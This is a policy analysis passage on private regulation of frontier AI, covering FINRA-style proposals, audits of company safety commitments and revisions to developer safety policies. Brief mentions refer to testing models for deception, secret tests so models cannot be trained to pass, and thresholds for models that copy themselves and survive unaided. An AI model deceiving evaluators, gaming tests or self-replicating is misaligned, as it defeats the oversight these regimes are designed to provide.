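Regulatory markets work best when officials can count the outcome. If banks under one regulator keep approving fraudulent payments, the government will soon notice. Catastrophes are too rare for the government to spot a lax regulator this quickly. Suppose a government allows each model no more than one catastrophe per 1,000 years of use, and 20 models are in use. A regulator that allowed ten times that risk would permit an average of one catastrophe every five years, but there would still be a 55% chance of none in its first three years.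 Its record would then look as good as a strict competitor's. The government would have to judge regulators by their tests instead of their results, which requires the technical knowledge that it turned to private regulators to supply. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulatory markets will not always work or be appropriate. These markets are better suited to fraud, hiring discrimination and car accidents than to the dangers that safety policies mainly address.

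### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Hadfield and Clark would require developers to buy regulation, but Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make participation optional. Under Ball's plan, a statute would allow government to authorize and oversee any number of private bodies. Developers could opt in to one of these bodies, which would certify those that met a heightened standard of care. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance. Ball would have them oversee the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses internally, because a legal definition of a "frontier model" soon goes out of date.

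Certified developers would gain protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. If a criminal used a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could try to sue the developer for releasing the chatbot without enough safeguards, but a certified developer would be protected from that claim. Other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply. Ball also thinks a private body could help developers share safety information that antitrust law might stop them from exchanging directly.

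This protection is valuable to developers because they cannot predict what millions of customers will do or what a jury will award. But the hospital loses a possible source of compensation, and the criminal is unlikely to have the money. The bargain is fair to the public only if certified developers prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), Zephyr Teachout objects more broadly to the industry's own proposals, including a regulator that deals only with AI. She thinks they would free AI companies from the law that applies to everyone else.

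Ball addresses the democratic deficit less fully than Hadfield and Clark do. Under Ball's proposal, legislators would create the system and officials would oversee the private bodies, but those bodies would develop competing technical standards, and a developer that disliked all of them could opt out and risk being sued. The system therefore could not stop a model whose developer accepted that risk. Ball hopes for "a modicum of order" and does not think absolute control of AI development is achievable.

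Members of Congress have since proposed private bodies of this general kind. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes draft bills, released by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, that include private auditors called Independent Verification Organizations.

### How FINRA is supervised

The proposals that drew the most attention in 2026 are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA says it oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people. It can investigate, fine and expel its members, and expulsion can close a firm because most brokers cannot, in practice, do business outside FINRA.

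The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them, as Thomas explains. The SEC can also enforce securities law against brokers directly. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board includes 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

The SEC once had less power. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier 2026), another Cato publication, traces the system back to 1934, when Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. Congress later extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, which produced FINRA's predecessor. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975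 Congress gave the SEC more power to review decisions, change rules and enforce the law itself. Frazier describes this as a shift from holding power in reserve to taking a direct part in regulation.

Supervision of FINRA therefore depends on a statute that lets a public agency overrule it, an agency that understands the business well enough to know when to do so, and courts that will hear appeals. Copying FINRA's board and funding would not reproduce these conditions.

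### The proposals from Hassabis and Google

On July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a body modeled on FINRA. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted it operating before the end of the year. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a Standards Body overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry, with a board that would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds would count as frontier-class, wherever it came from.

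At first, developers would voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. It would update the tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones so that companies could not train their models to pass. Once the method proved reliable, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it on the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

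This goes further than any voluntary commitment, because a developer could no longer overrule a bad result. But Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the method was reliable enough to become compulsory, or whether a slowdown was necessary. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules.

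The plan had unusually wide support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former chief AI adviser, who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the administration considered it after technology leaders complained about the improvised restrictions on new models.

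Google had published its own version three weeks before Hassabis's essay. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls the body a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, though Pielemeier and colleagues call it the Federal AI Regulation Organization. Industry would pay for it, and its board would combine independent directors with company representatives. A federal agency would supervise it and hold a final veto. Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department.

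Under Google's proposal, each developer would publish its own safety policy, with its own risk thresholds. Before releasing a materially new model, it would attest to the FARO that it had followed the policy. At first, an independent auditor would check once a year whether it had done so. The company could respond to the findings and propose corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, auditors could test models against those instead. Google's own summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), describes the audits as voluntary.

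In the first stage, an auditor could approve a developer with a reckless threshold if the developer had kept to it. The public would not see the report. Pielemeier and colleagues interpret the scheme as certification by the companies rather than a discretionary government power to block a release. The second stage could change this, but Google gives no date for it.

Google separates frontier AI from everyday AI. It wants a special body to handle frontier AI's dangers to national security and public safety, but for everyday AI it mostly wants to adapt existing law. The division is sensible in some ways, since a bioweapon and a misleading chatbot call for different expertise. But Tech Policy Press's *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* points out that the company is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

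### Does public authorization keep a decision public?

Legislators can overrule or abolish a body they authorized, but the body will keep making the decisions if nobody uses that power or officials do not know how to use it. Three problems could lead to that outcome.

One risk is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Kahn collects several complaints about FINRA. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, said its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year, when SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises firms that work on securities lawsuits, so it has some interest in finding lapses, but the gap is hard to dismiss. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen,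 Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) adds the example of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

Thomas replies that good design can limit capture. Independent governors should outnumber those from industry by two or three, and each new one should need majority support from both sides. A charge on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, so that no single developer could threaten its budget. Rivals would also want to see one another inspected. That last incentive may be weaker than it sounds, because FINRA has thousands of members but only about five laboratories work at the frontier, and five companies can easily find that they would all benefit from a weak rule. Nguyen and colleagues go further and would allow no industry money for defining what "safe" means. Companies would pay for shared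 testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public would do the testing.

A single body at least avoids the danger that regulators will compete by being lenient. If developers choose and pay their regulator, as they would under both Ball's plan and regulatory markets, they have a reason to pick the one that requires the least of them. The usual proposed solution is for government to set a minimum standard and remove regulators that fall below it. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and Hadfield and Clark rely on licenses and audits. Frazier, who wants several specialized bodies, would have them check one another's work above a common federal minimum. These measures can work if officials can recognize a lenient regulator before a disaster occurs. Anthropic's idea of assigning evaluators at random is simpler because it takes the choice away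 from the developer.

Each of these replies depends on a competent government, but the main reason for private rule-making is that government lacks expertise. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. The SEC knows how to supervise private regulators but not how to test a model for biological dangers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body with the most relevant knowledge, lost its director in July 2026 after about three months in the job.

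Supporters can answer that checking work takes fewer experts than doing it, just as a court can review an engineering decision without designing the bridge. That is plausible for procedures and records, but less so for a dispute over whether a new model's test results are alarming. If the government has to hire good testers anyway, it may as well have them do the assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. The case for delegating to FINRA is much stronger because it has thousands of members.

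The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas looks for independence in the private body's board, which the president could not dismiss. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, likewise prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. This independence protects technical judgments from a president who wants to reward or punish a company, but it also makes the board less accountable to voters, who elect the president and not the board. Critics on the right have called self-regulatory bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state". The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) quotes this phrase but defends the idea of such a body for AI.

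Under the Constitution, Congress generally cannot give private parties power to coerce others unless public officials keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Frazier sees a dilemma in how closely to supervise private bodies. Loose supervision lets them use public power without answering for it, but tight supervision brings the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

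Frazier proposes dividing the work. Private bodies would research, test and audit, and CAISI would define which models the rules cover. A federal agency would make any decision to force disclosure, punish a developer or block a model, or would promptly review such decisions before they took effect. Frazier argues that regulation should be "unmistakably governmental where coercion begins". Although Frazier writes for a libertarian think tank, this position is close to that of Wheeler and the other critics of self-regulation on the fourth of the five decisions, who can stop a model.

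## Whether companies kept, changed or dropped their promises

No government assigned anyone to check whether companies kept the promises they made in Washington and Seoul. Outside researchers have tried to check, mostly using documents the companies publish themselves. The evidence is patchy, but it shows that companies differed widely in what they did and that several leading developers later weakened some of their most demanding promises.

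### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the White House commitments and covers all 16 signatories. Because the commitments do not specify what would count as keeping them, the researchers divided the text into 30 smaller promises, called indicators, with two to seven for each of the eight commitments. A company earned one point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met.

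Wang and colleagues considered only what companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two scorers initially agreed in 363 cases, or about 76%. This is weaker agreement than it may seem, because two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

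Anthropic's score for protecting model weights shows how the method works. The commitment has three indicators: keeping the weights in a secure environment, running a program to detect disloyal staff, and limiting access to people whose job requires it. Anthropic earned the first point by describing security measures meant specifically to protect its weights, and the second by indicating in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it had an insider risk program. It missed the third because the policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically mention restricting access to the weights. This gave Anthropic two out of three, or 67%. An outsider cannot tell from the score whether Anthropic failed to restrict access or restricted it without saying so.

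Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that the 16 companies averaged 17% and that 11 of them scored zero. Those figures count Palantir as zero, but the paper's score tables give it all three points. If the tables are right, the average is 23%, still the lowest for any commitment, and ten companies scored zero.

A score of zero for protecting model weights is weak evidence that a company broke its promise. The companies promised to protect their weights but did not promise to publish how, and too much detail could help a thief. Some signatories also largely do not develop models. Still, each of the three indicators was met by at least one company on the basis of public documents, so the others could probably have disclosed more without weakening their security.

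The companies averaged 53% across all eight commitments. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September.

The kind of company may have mattered more than the date it signed, so the first signatories' higher scores don't necessarily mean they took their promises more seriously. Six of those seven companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, and those six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group, though one company is limited evidence. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the first group's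 ordinary business fitted the commitments better.

Some points were also too easy to earn. Fourteen companies received full marks for watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated content, several because they made no audio or images to mark. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. Without the four indicators in this commitment, the average score for all companies falls from 53% to about 47%. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step because the White House had not defined what protecting children would require.

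A score of zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise on the commitment to report publicly, because companies had promised to publish. The average score on this commitment was 64%. Only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had reported safety evaluations of their main model. OpenAI lost points for not reporting its model's limitations or appropriate uses.

Even these companies could argue that they owed no report, if they never released a model powerful enough to be covered. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any released at the time, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's main model regardless, which is reasonable for learning how companies behave but less so for finding breaches.

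Companies' own accounts of their compliance are not reliable. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing documents about its models. Wang and colleagues did not accept this because the commitment called for sharing beyond what is public. Salesforce took credit for a program that rewards people who find security flaws, but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about them, but Anthropic still decides what counts as meeting them.

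The scores do not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model has to describe it anyway. To measure the commitments' effect, researchers would need to know what each company had planned to do without them. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments.

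### Who published a safety policy after Seoul

The main Seoul promise is easier to check. Each signatory was to publish a safety policy by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Of the 20 companies that eventually signed, 12 have published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR (2025) named the same 12 in March 2025, and Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, still counted 12 as of December 2025, so the other eight had not caught up by then.

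Sources differ on whether six or eight companies lack a policy for managing severe risks from advanced models. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six have published no policy or similar document: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has summarized its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document is a policy for severe risks, so eight is the better count.

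Every company in the first group of signatories that most people would call a frontier developer published a policy. The promise had less effect elsewhere. Mistral did not publish a policy, although its home country, France, hosted the summit that served as the deadline and so had an obvious reason to press for one. None of the three Chinese signatories published one either, although 17 Chinese companies made separate safety commitments through a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

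### Grading what the policies promise

A company could keep the promise to publish by posting a few vague pages. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, therefore graded the contents of the 12 policies. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. A policy scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the practice and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

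On external audits, for example, G42 scored 90% for committing to have outsiders check every year whether it complies with its policy. Anthropic scored 75% because its roughly annual outside review covers whether the company followed its procedures but not whether the results were adequate. OpenAI scored 50% for requiring outside checks of its security and safeguards but not of its compliance with the policy as a whole.

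Overall, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy, which may explain some of G42's high ranking.

These figures measure how much a company's policy promises compared with a standard the graders call aspirational, not how many of its promises the company kept. A company that wrote a detailed policy and ignored it would therefore score higher than a careful company with a short policy. Rankings also depend on what the grader counts. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

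The companies' policies say much more about how they decide whether a model goes ahead than about how much danger would lead them to refuse. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for describing the decision process, but none reached 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. At Seoul they had promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, but words such as "severe" and "acceptable" do not let an outsider judge when a company has reached one.

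No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The grading covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic has since made part of this promise in version 3.0, where it promises not to restrict what reviewers of its risk reports publish, except for confidential information.

Companies could have written better policies by copying from one another. A policy that combined the best provision any of the 12 had written on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The largest gap was in governance, where companies could borrow established practices such as internal audits from banking and other industries. The best provisions on risk analysis would score only 39% even when combined, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to analyze AI risks well.

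### How developers rewrote their policies

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their policies while Stelling and colleagues were grading them. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024. The new version drops the figure and the dates and refers only to "historical rates". It also no longer names the three internal councils that could be involved in decisions, and mentions an "appropriate governance function" instead. Finally, it lets the company justify releasing a model partly on the grounds that the model adds little to the danger competitors have already created.

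In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. In the August version, it dropped that promise and said only that it "may" give qualified outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It also removed specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft thresholds in cyberattack tests. The company had committed to share test results, but it released the model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

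The order of events does not prove that xAI changed its thresholds to suit its model. A company may revise a threshold because it was badly chosen, or simplify a public document without changing how its staff work. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company, and without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a company was fixing a mistake or weakening its commitment.

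In the 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set up a "dedicated workstream" to find new kinds of risk and acknowledged that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to such a search in the April 2025 revision.

In the same revision, OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the rival had done this and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's reason is that a reckless release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much one careful company can reduce it.

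If criminals can already get good advice on attacking a power grid from one chatbot, a second chatbot that refuses them prevents less harm than it otherwise would. But this argument works only if the two models are about equally useful to criminals, and OpenAI itself would judge whether they are. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's also protects the public less than it seems to. If every developer followed the same rule, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. Stelling and colleagues give a similar warning about policies that measure risk against competitors.

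### Anthropic's promise to halt

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Some early changes loosened the rules. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six months of accumulated improvements to a model, because it found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards when a model could copy itself and survive on its own, and required only more tests and faster preparation instead.

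The promise to halt survived these revisions. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In line with that commitment, it released Claude Opus 4 that month with the stronger protections as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping to make weapons.

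Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, ended the unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. One executive told Time magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

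Anthropic replaced the old promise with three narrower ones that depend on its competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Version 3.0 uses the same test for its automated research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
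| There is strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and to delay until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

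The table leaves out the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors have equally powerful models, and only one of the competitors is careful. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and the second holds only if every competitor is careful. A single reckless company close to the frontier is therefore enough to release Anthropic from any promise to delay.

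Both promises also apply only if there is clear or strong evidence about what competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgment. If Anthropic kept the first promise and paused, its competitors would have time to catch up, so the promise would tend to expire.

Many outside observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider laboratories' safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but not enough to interfere much with its business. Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect". Without a definite threshold that forces a decision, a company could accept a little more risk with each model and never reach a point where it had to stop.

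Anthropic can reply that it changed the rule openly, before it had to apply it, and explained the change at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast these explanations favorably with the silence of other companies. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside reviews. Under version 3.0, if it relies partly on the recklessness of others to justify going ahead, it must describe what it has done to encourage regulation. METR's 2023 advice had likewise allowed a developer to continue on these grounds once it had exhausted the alternatives.

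This defense is stronger against the charge of dishonesty than against the charge that the promise was worth little. A promise to halt matters most when halting would be a heavy burden, and in 2023 anyone could foresee that competitors might not halt too. Anthropic kept the promise while the burden was relatively small and withdrew it when the burden looked likely to become large. Its reasons may be good, but outsiders who relied on the promise were mistaken about when it would hold.

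The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul. The signatories promised to stop if no safeguard is enough, with no exception for reckless competitors. Since each company sets its own thresholds, Anthropic could argue that what counts as intolerable depends on what others have already released. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could argue the same from their own clauses on competitors. But if a company can raise its threshold whenever a rival behaves badly, the promise to stop, which is the strongest in the Seoul text, does not guarantee that any company ever will.

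### What follows for the three views

Low scores are limited evidence for critics' claim that public decisions passed to companies. Even if all 16 companies had scored 100% in Wang and colleagues' assessment, they would still have chosen their own thresholds and judged their own results. Keeping promises makes a company more reliable but does not make it answerable to the public. Only one of the 30 indicators directly measures whether companies shared nonpublic information with a government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it, by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

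The revisions are better evidence for the critics. Each company changed its own rules without needing outside agreement, which is the fifth decision, and some used that power to loosen their limits on acceptable risk, the first decision. The evidence for a loss of public debate is less consistent. Newspapers covered the end of Anthropic's promise to halt, and people argued about whether ending it was justified. Few people are likely to notice an edit like Google DeepMind's change from a doubling to "historical rates" unless a researcher compares the two versions line by line.

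For people who see the promises as a stopgap, the 12 policies are an achievement, because legislators who want to require audits, regular testing or protection for whistleblowers can point to at least one company that has already promised each of them. The promises to halt are less encouraging, because legislators who copy the current policies will also copy the exceptions for competitors. However, a law that binds every developer in a country removes much of the reason for those exceptions. Penalties for breaking a published policy, such as California's, could also encourage companies to promise less.

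This evidence on compliance does not show whether the promises delayed a law. The same low scores might lead one legislator to give companies more time and another to introduce a bill, so finding out requires looking at what legislators did.

Plain self-regulation is one of the weaker forms of private rule-making, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written that their standards may depend on those of their rivals. The case for supervision is stronger, especially for the security of model weights. The public cannot check a company's security in detail without helping thieves, but an inspector with a legal right of access and a duty of confidentiality could.

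## Whether voluntary rules delay law: theory and other industries

Companies can delay a law by making voluntary promises, even if they keep every one. Keeping them may even delay the law for longer, because people then have less reason to demand one. Economists have modeled how this works, and other researchers have tested parts of the theory. Most of their evidence is about the environment, where companies were making voluntary commitments decades before anyone asked them for promises about AI.

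### How an industry can forestall a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that companies can prevent a law by acting first and improving matters just enough that a campaign for one is no longer worthwhile. People who want a law have to find one another, raise money and lobby, and they will do so only if they expect to gain more than they spend.

Suppose a law against pollution would be worth 100 to the public, and organizing to get it would cost 40. If the companies do nothing, the public organizes, gets the law and comes out 60 ahead. But if the companies first make voluntary cuts worth 61, the law would add only 39, which is less than the cost of getting it, so the public doesn't organize.

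The companies have avoided the law by providing about three-fifths of its benefit. Yet the public is slightly better off, with 61 instead of 60, because it spent nothing on politics. Thomas Lyon gives further reasons for optimism in the Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003). Companies that act voluntarily can choose their own technology, which an inflexible law might not allow. If their efforts fall short, citizens can still campaign, using the resources they saved. By this reasoning, evidence that a promise forestalled a law is not enough to show that it harmed the public.

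This result depends on assumptions that may not hold, including that the public can tell what the voluntary action is worth. If people believe it is worth 61 when it is worth 20, nobody campaigns and the public ends up with 20 instead of 60. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, accept that self-regulation can save costs, but only if companies make a genuine effort.

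The action also has to last. A factory rarely removes pollution controls it has already bought, but a company can withdraw a promise. Suppose the public loses interest after the promise, and a new campaign would cost 90 instead of 40. The companies could then cut their voluntary action from 61 to 11 without provoking one.

The totals don't show who gains and who loses. People who live near the factories get protection worth 61 instead of 100, while whoever would have paid for the campaign saves 40. If the residents wouldn't have paid for it, they lose 39. The model also counts political argument only as a cost. Anyone who values public debate in itself has to weigh its loss against the public's net gain, which is only 1 in this example.

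Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory with data on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that this growth led companies to reduce their releases. The finding supports the claim that companies act when they feel threatened by regulation, but it does not show that their action then prevented a law.

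### Experiments on support for regulation

In the model, people give up on a law only after weighing what the companies have offered. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how people actually respond by running experiments on three groups that demand environmental regulation: voters, activists and government officials. The activists included 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, and 1,722 signers of an online petition about climate change.

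The researchers asked participants whether the government should adopt a strict rule, such as a ban on selling bluefin tuna. Then they asked again, telling participants to suppose that companies had taken voluntary steps. They did this for six issues, varying how much the companies did and how many took part. In the tuna example, all or half of the fishing companies agreed to stay out of either 40% or 20% of the waters where the fish live. For a group of insecticides that may harm bees, the manufacturers offered farmers free safety training. In the more demanding version, they also stopped selling to farmers whose crops attract bees.

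Even fairly modest steps made all three groups less likely to want the strict rule, especially when every company in the industry took part. In a summary for the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra explains that how many companies took part mattered more than how much each one did. In the team's simulations, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases if companies did nothing. That fell to 16% if the whole industry made a shallow effort and to 4% if it made a deep one, so the shallow effort achieved about four-fifths of the deep one's reduction.

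This weakens the reassuring part of the model. In the example above, the companies had to offer more than 60 to avoid a law. If people are satisfied as soon as every company offers something, an industry-wide promise worth 20 might be enough, and the public would be worse off.

But the participants who changed their minds may have had good reasons. If every new car already gets 50 miles per gallon, a law that requires 60 achieves less than it would have before. Malhotra and colleagues also told participants to take the companies' action as given. Outside an experiment, people don't know whether a company will keep its promise.

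Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found much weaker effects when they used companies' real publicity. They ran two experiments with more than 2,800 participants selected to resemble the American population. In the first, reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Participants thought better of the company but were not more persuaded by its position on such a law.

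For the second experiment, Kim and colleagues chose the bee-harming insecticides because Malhotra's team had found the largest effect on that issue. To make it as easy as possible for participants to turn against a law, they presented Walmart's efforts along with praise from an environmental group and gave every participant arguments against regulation. Support for regulation instead rose by about 3 points out of 100.

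Two effects seem to have nearly canceled out. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, a belief associated with more support for regulation. But these readers also thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support. Dana and Nadler likewise start with two opposite predictions, that a company's action makes a law look unnecessary or that it makes people more willing to support one.

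Kim and colleagues also repeated the test of industry-wide action and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, and the result was only marginally significant.

This is better evidence about the general public than the earlier experiments, because Kim and colleagues used real pledges and registered their plans in advance. But they did not test activists or officials. They acknowledge that voluntary efforts could still make companies more credible when they lobby regulators, or persuade activists to pressure companies instead of legislators. In the model, a law fails because the people who would have organized for it decide not to. A promise could therefore forestall a law by persuading a few thousand campaigners, even if it changed few voters' minds.

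Critics can try to undo the effect by arguing that a promise is empty. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this on 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. One group read about voluntary action by retailers to reduce plastic waste, or by car importers to sell more climate-friendly cars. A second group read the same text followed by a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating how much they do for the environment. A third group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure.

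People who read the accusation rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than the neutral group did. However, they were not significantly more likely than the neutral group to support either mandatory progress reports or a law to reduce the use of plastic or of gasoline and diesel cars. Compared with people who had read only the companies' side, they were slightly more in favor of mandatory reports, by 0.16 points, but no more in favor of the stricter law.

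The effects differed between groups. Left-leaning participants and those who cared most about the environment became less supportive of government action after reading the companies' side, and the accusation did not raise their support above that of the neutral group. Right-leaning participants started with lower support, and the accusation increased it in some comparisons. These patterns come from dividing the sample after the fact, so they are only suggestive. But the promises seem to have reduced support among people who care about the environment, who are the most likely to campaign for an environmental law.

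No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' promises reduce support for an AI law. The closest study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals that differed in their aim, in whether government or technology companies were in charge, and in whether they were national or international. Putting safety ahead of innovation made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, about four times the effect of putting government in charge instead of companies.

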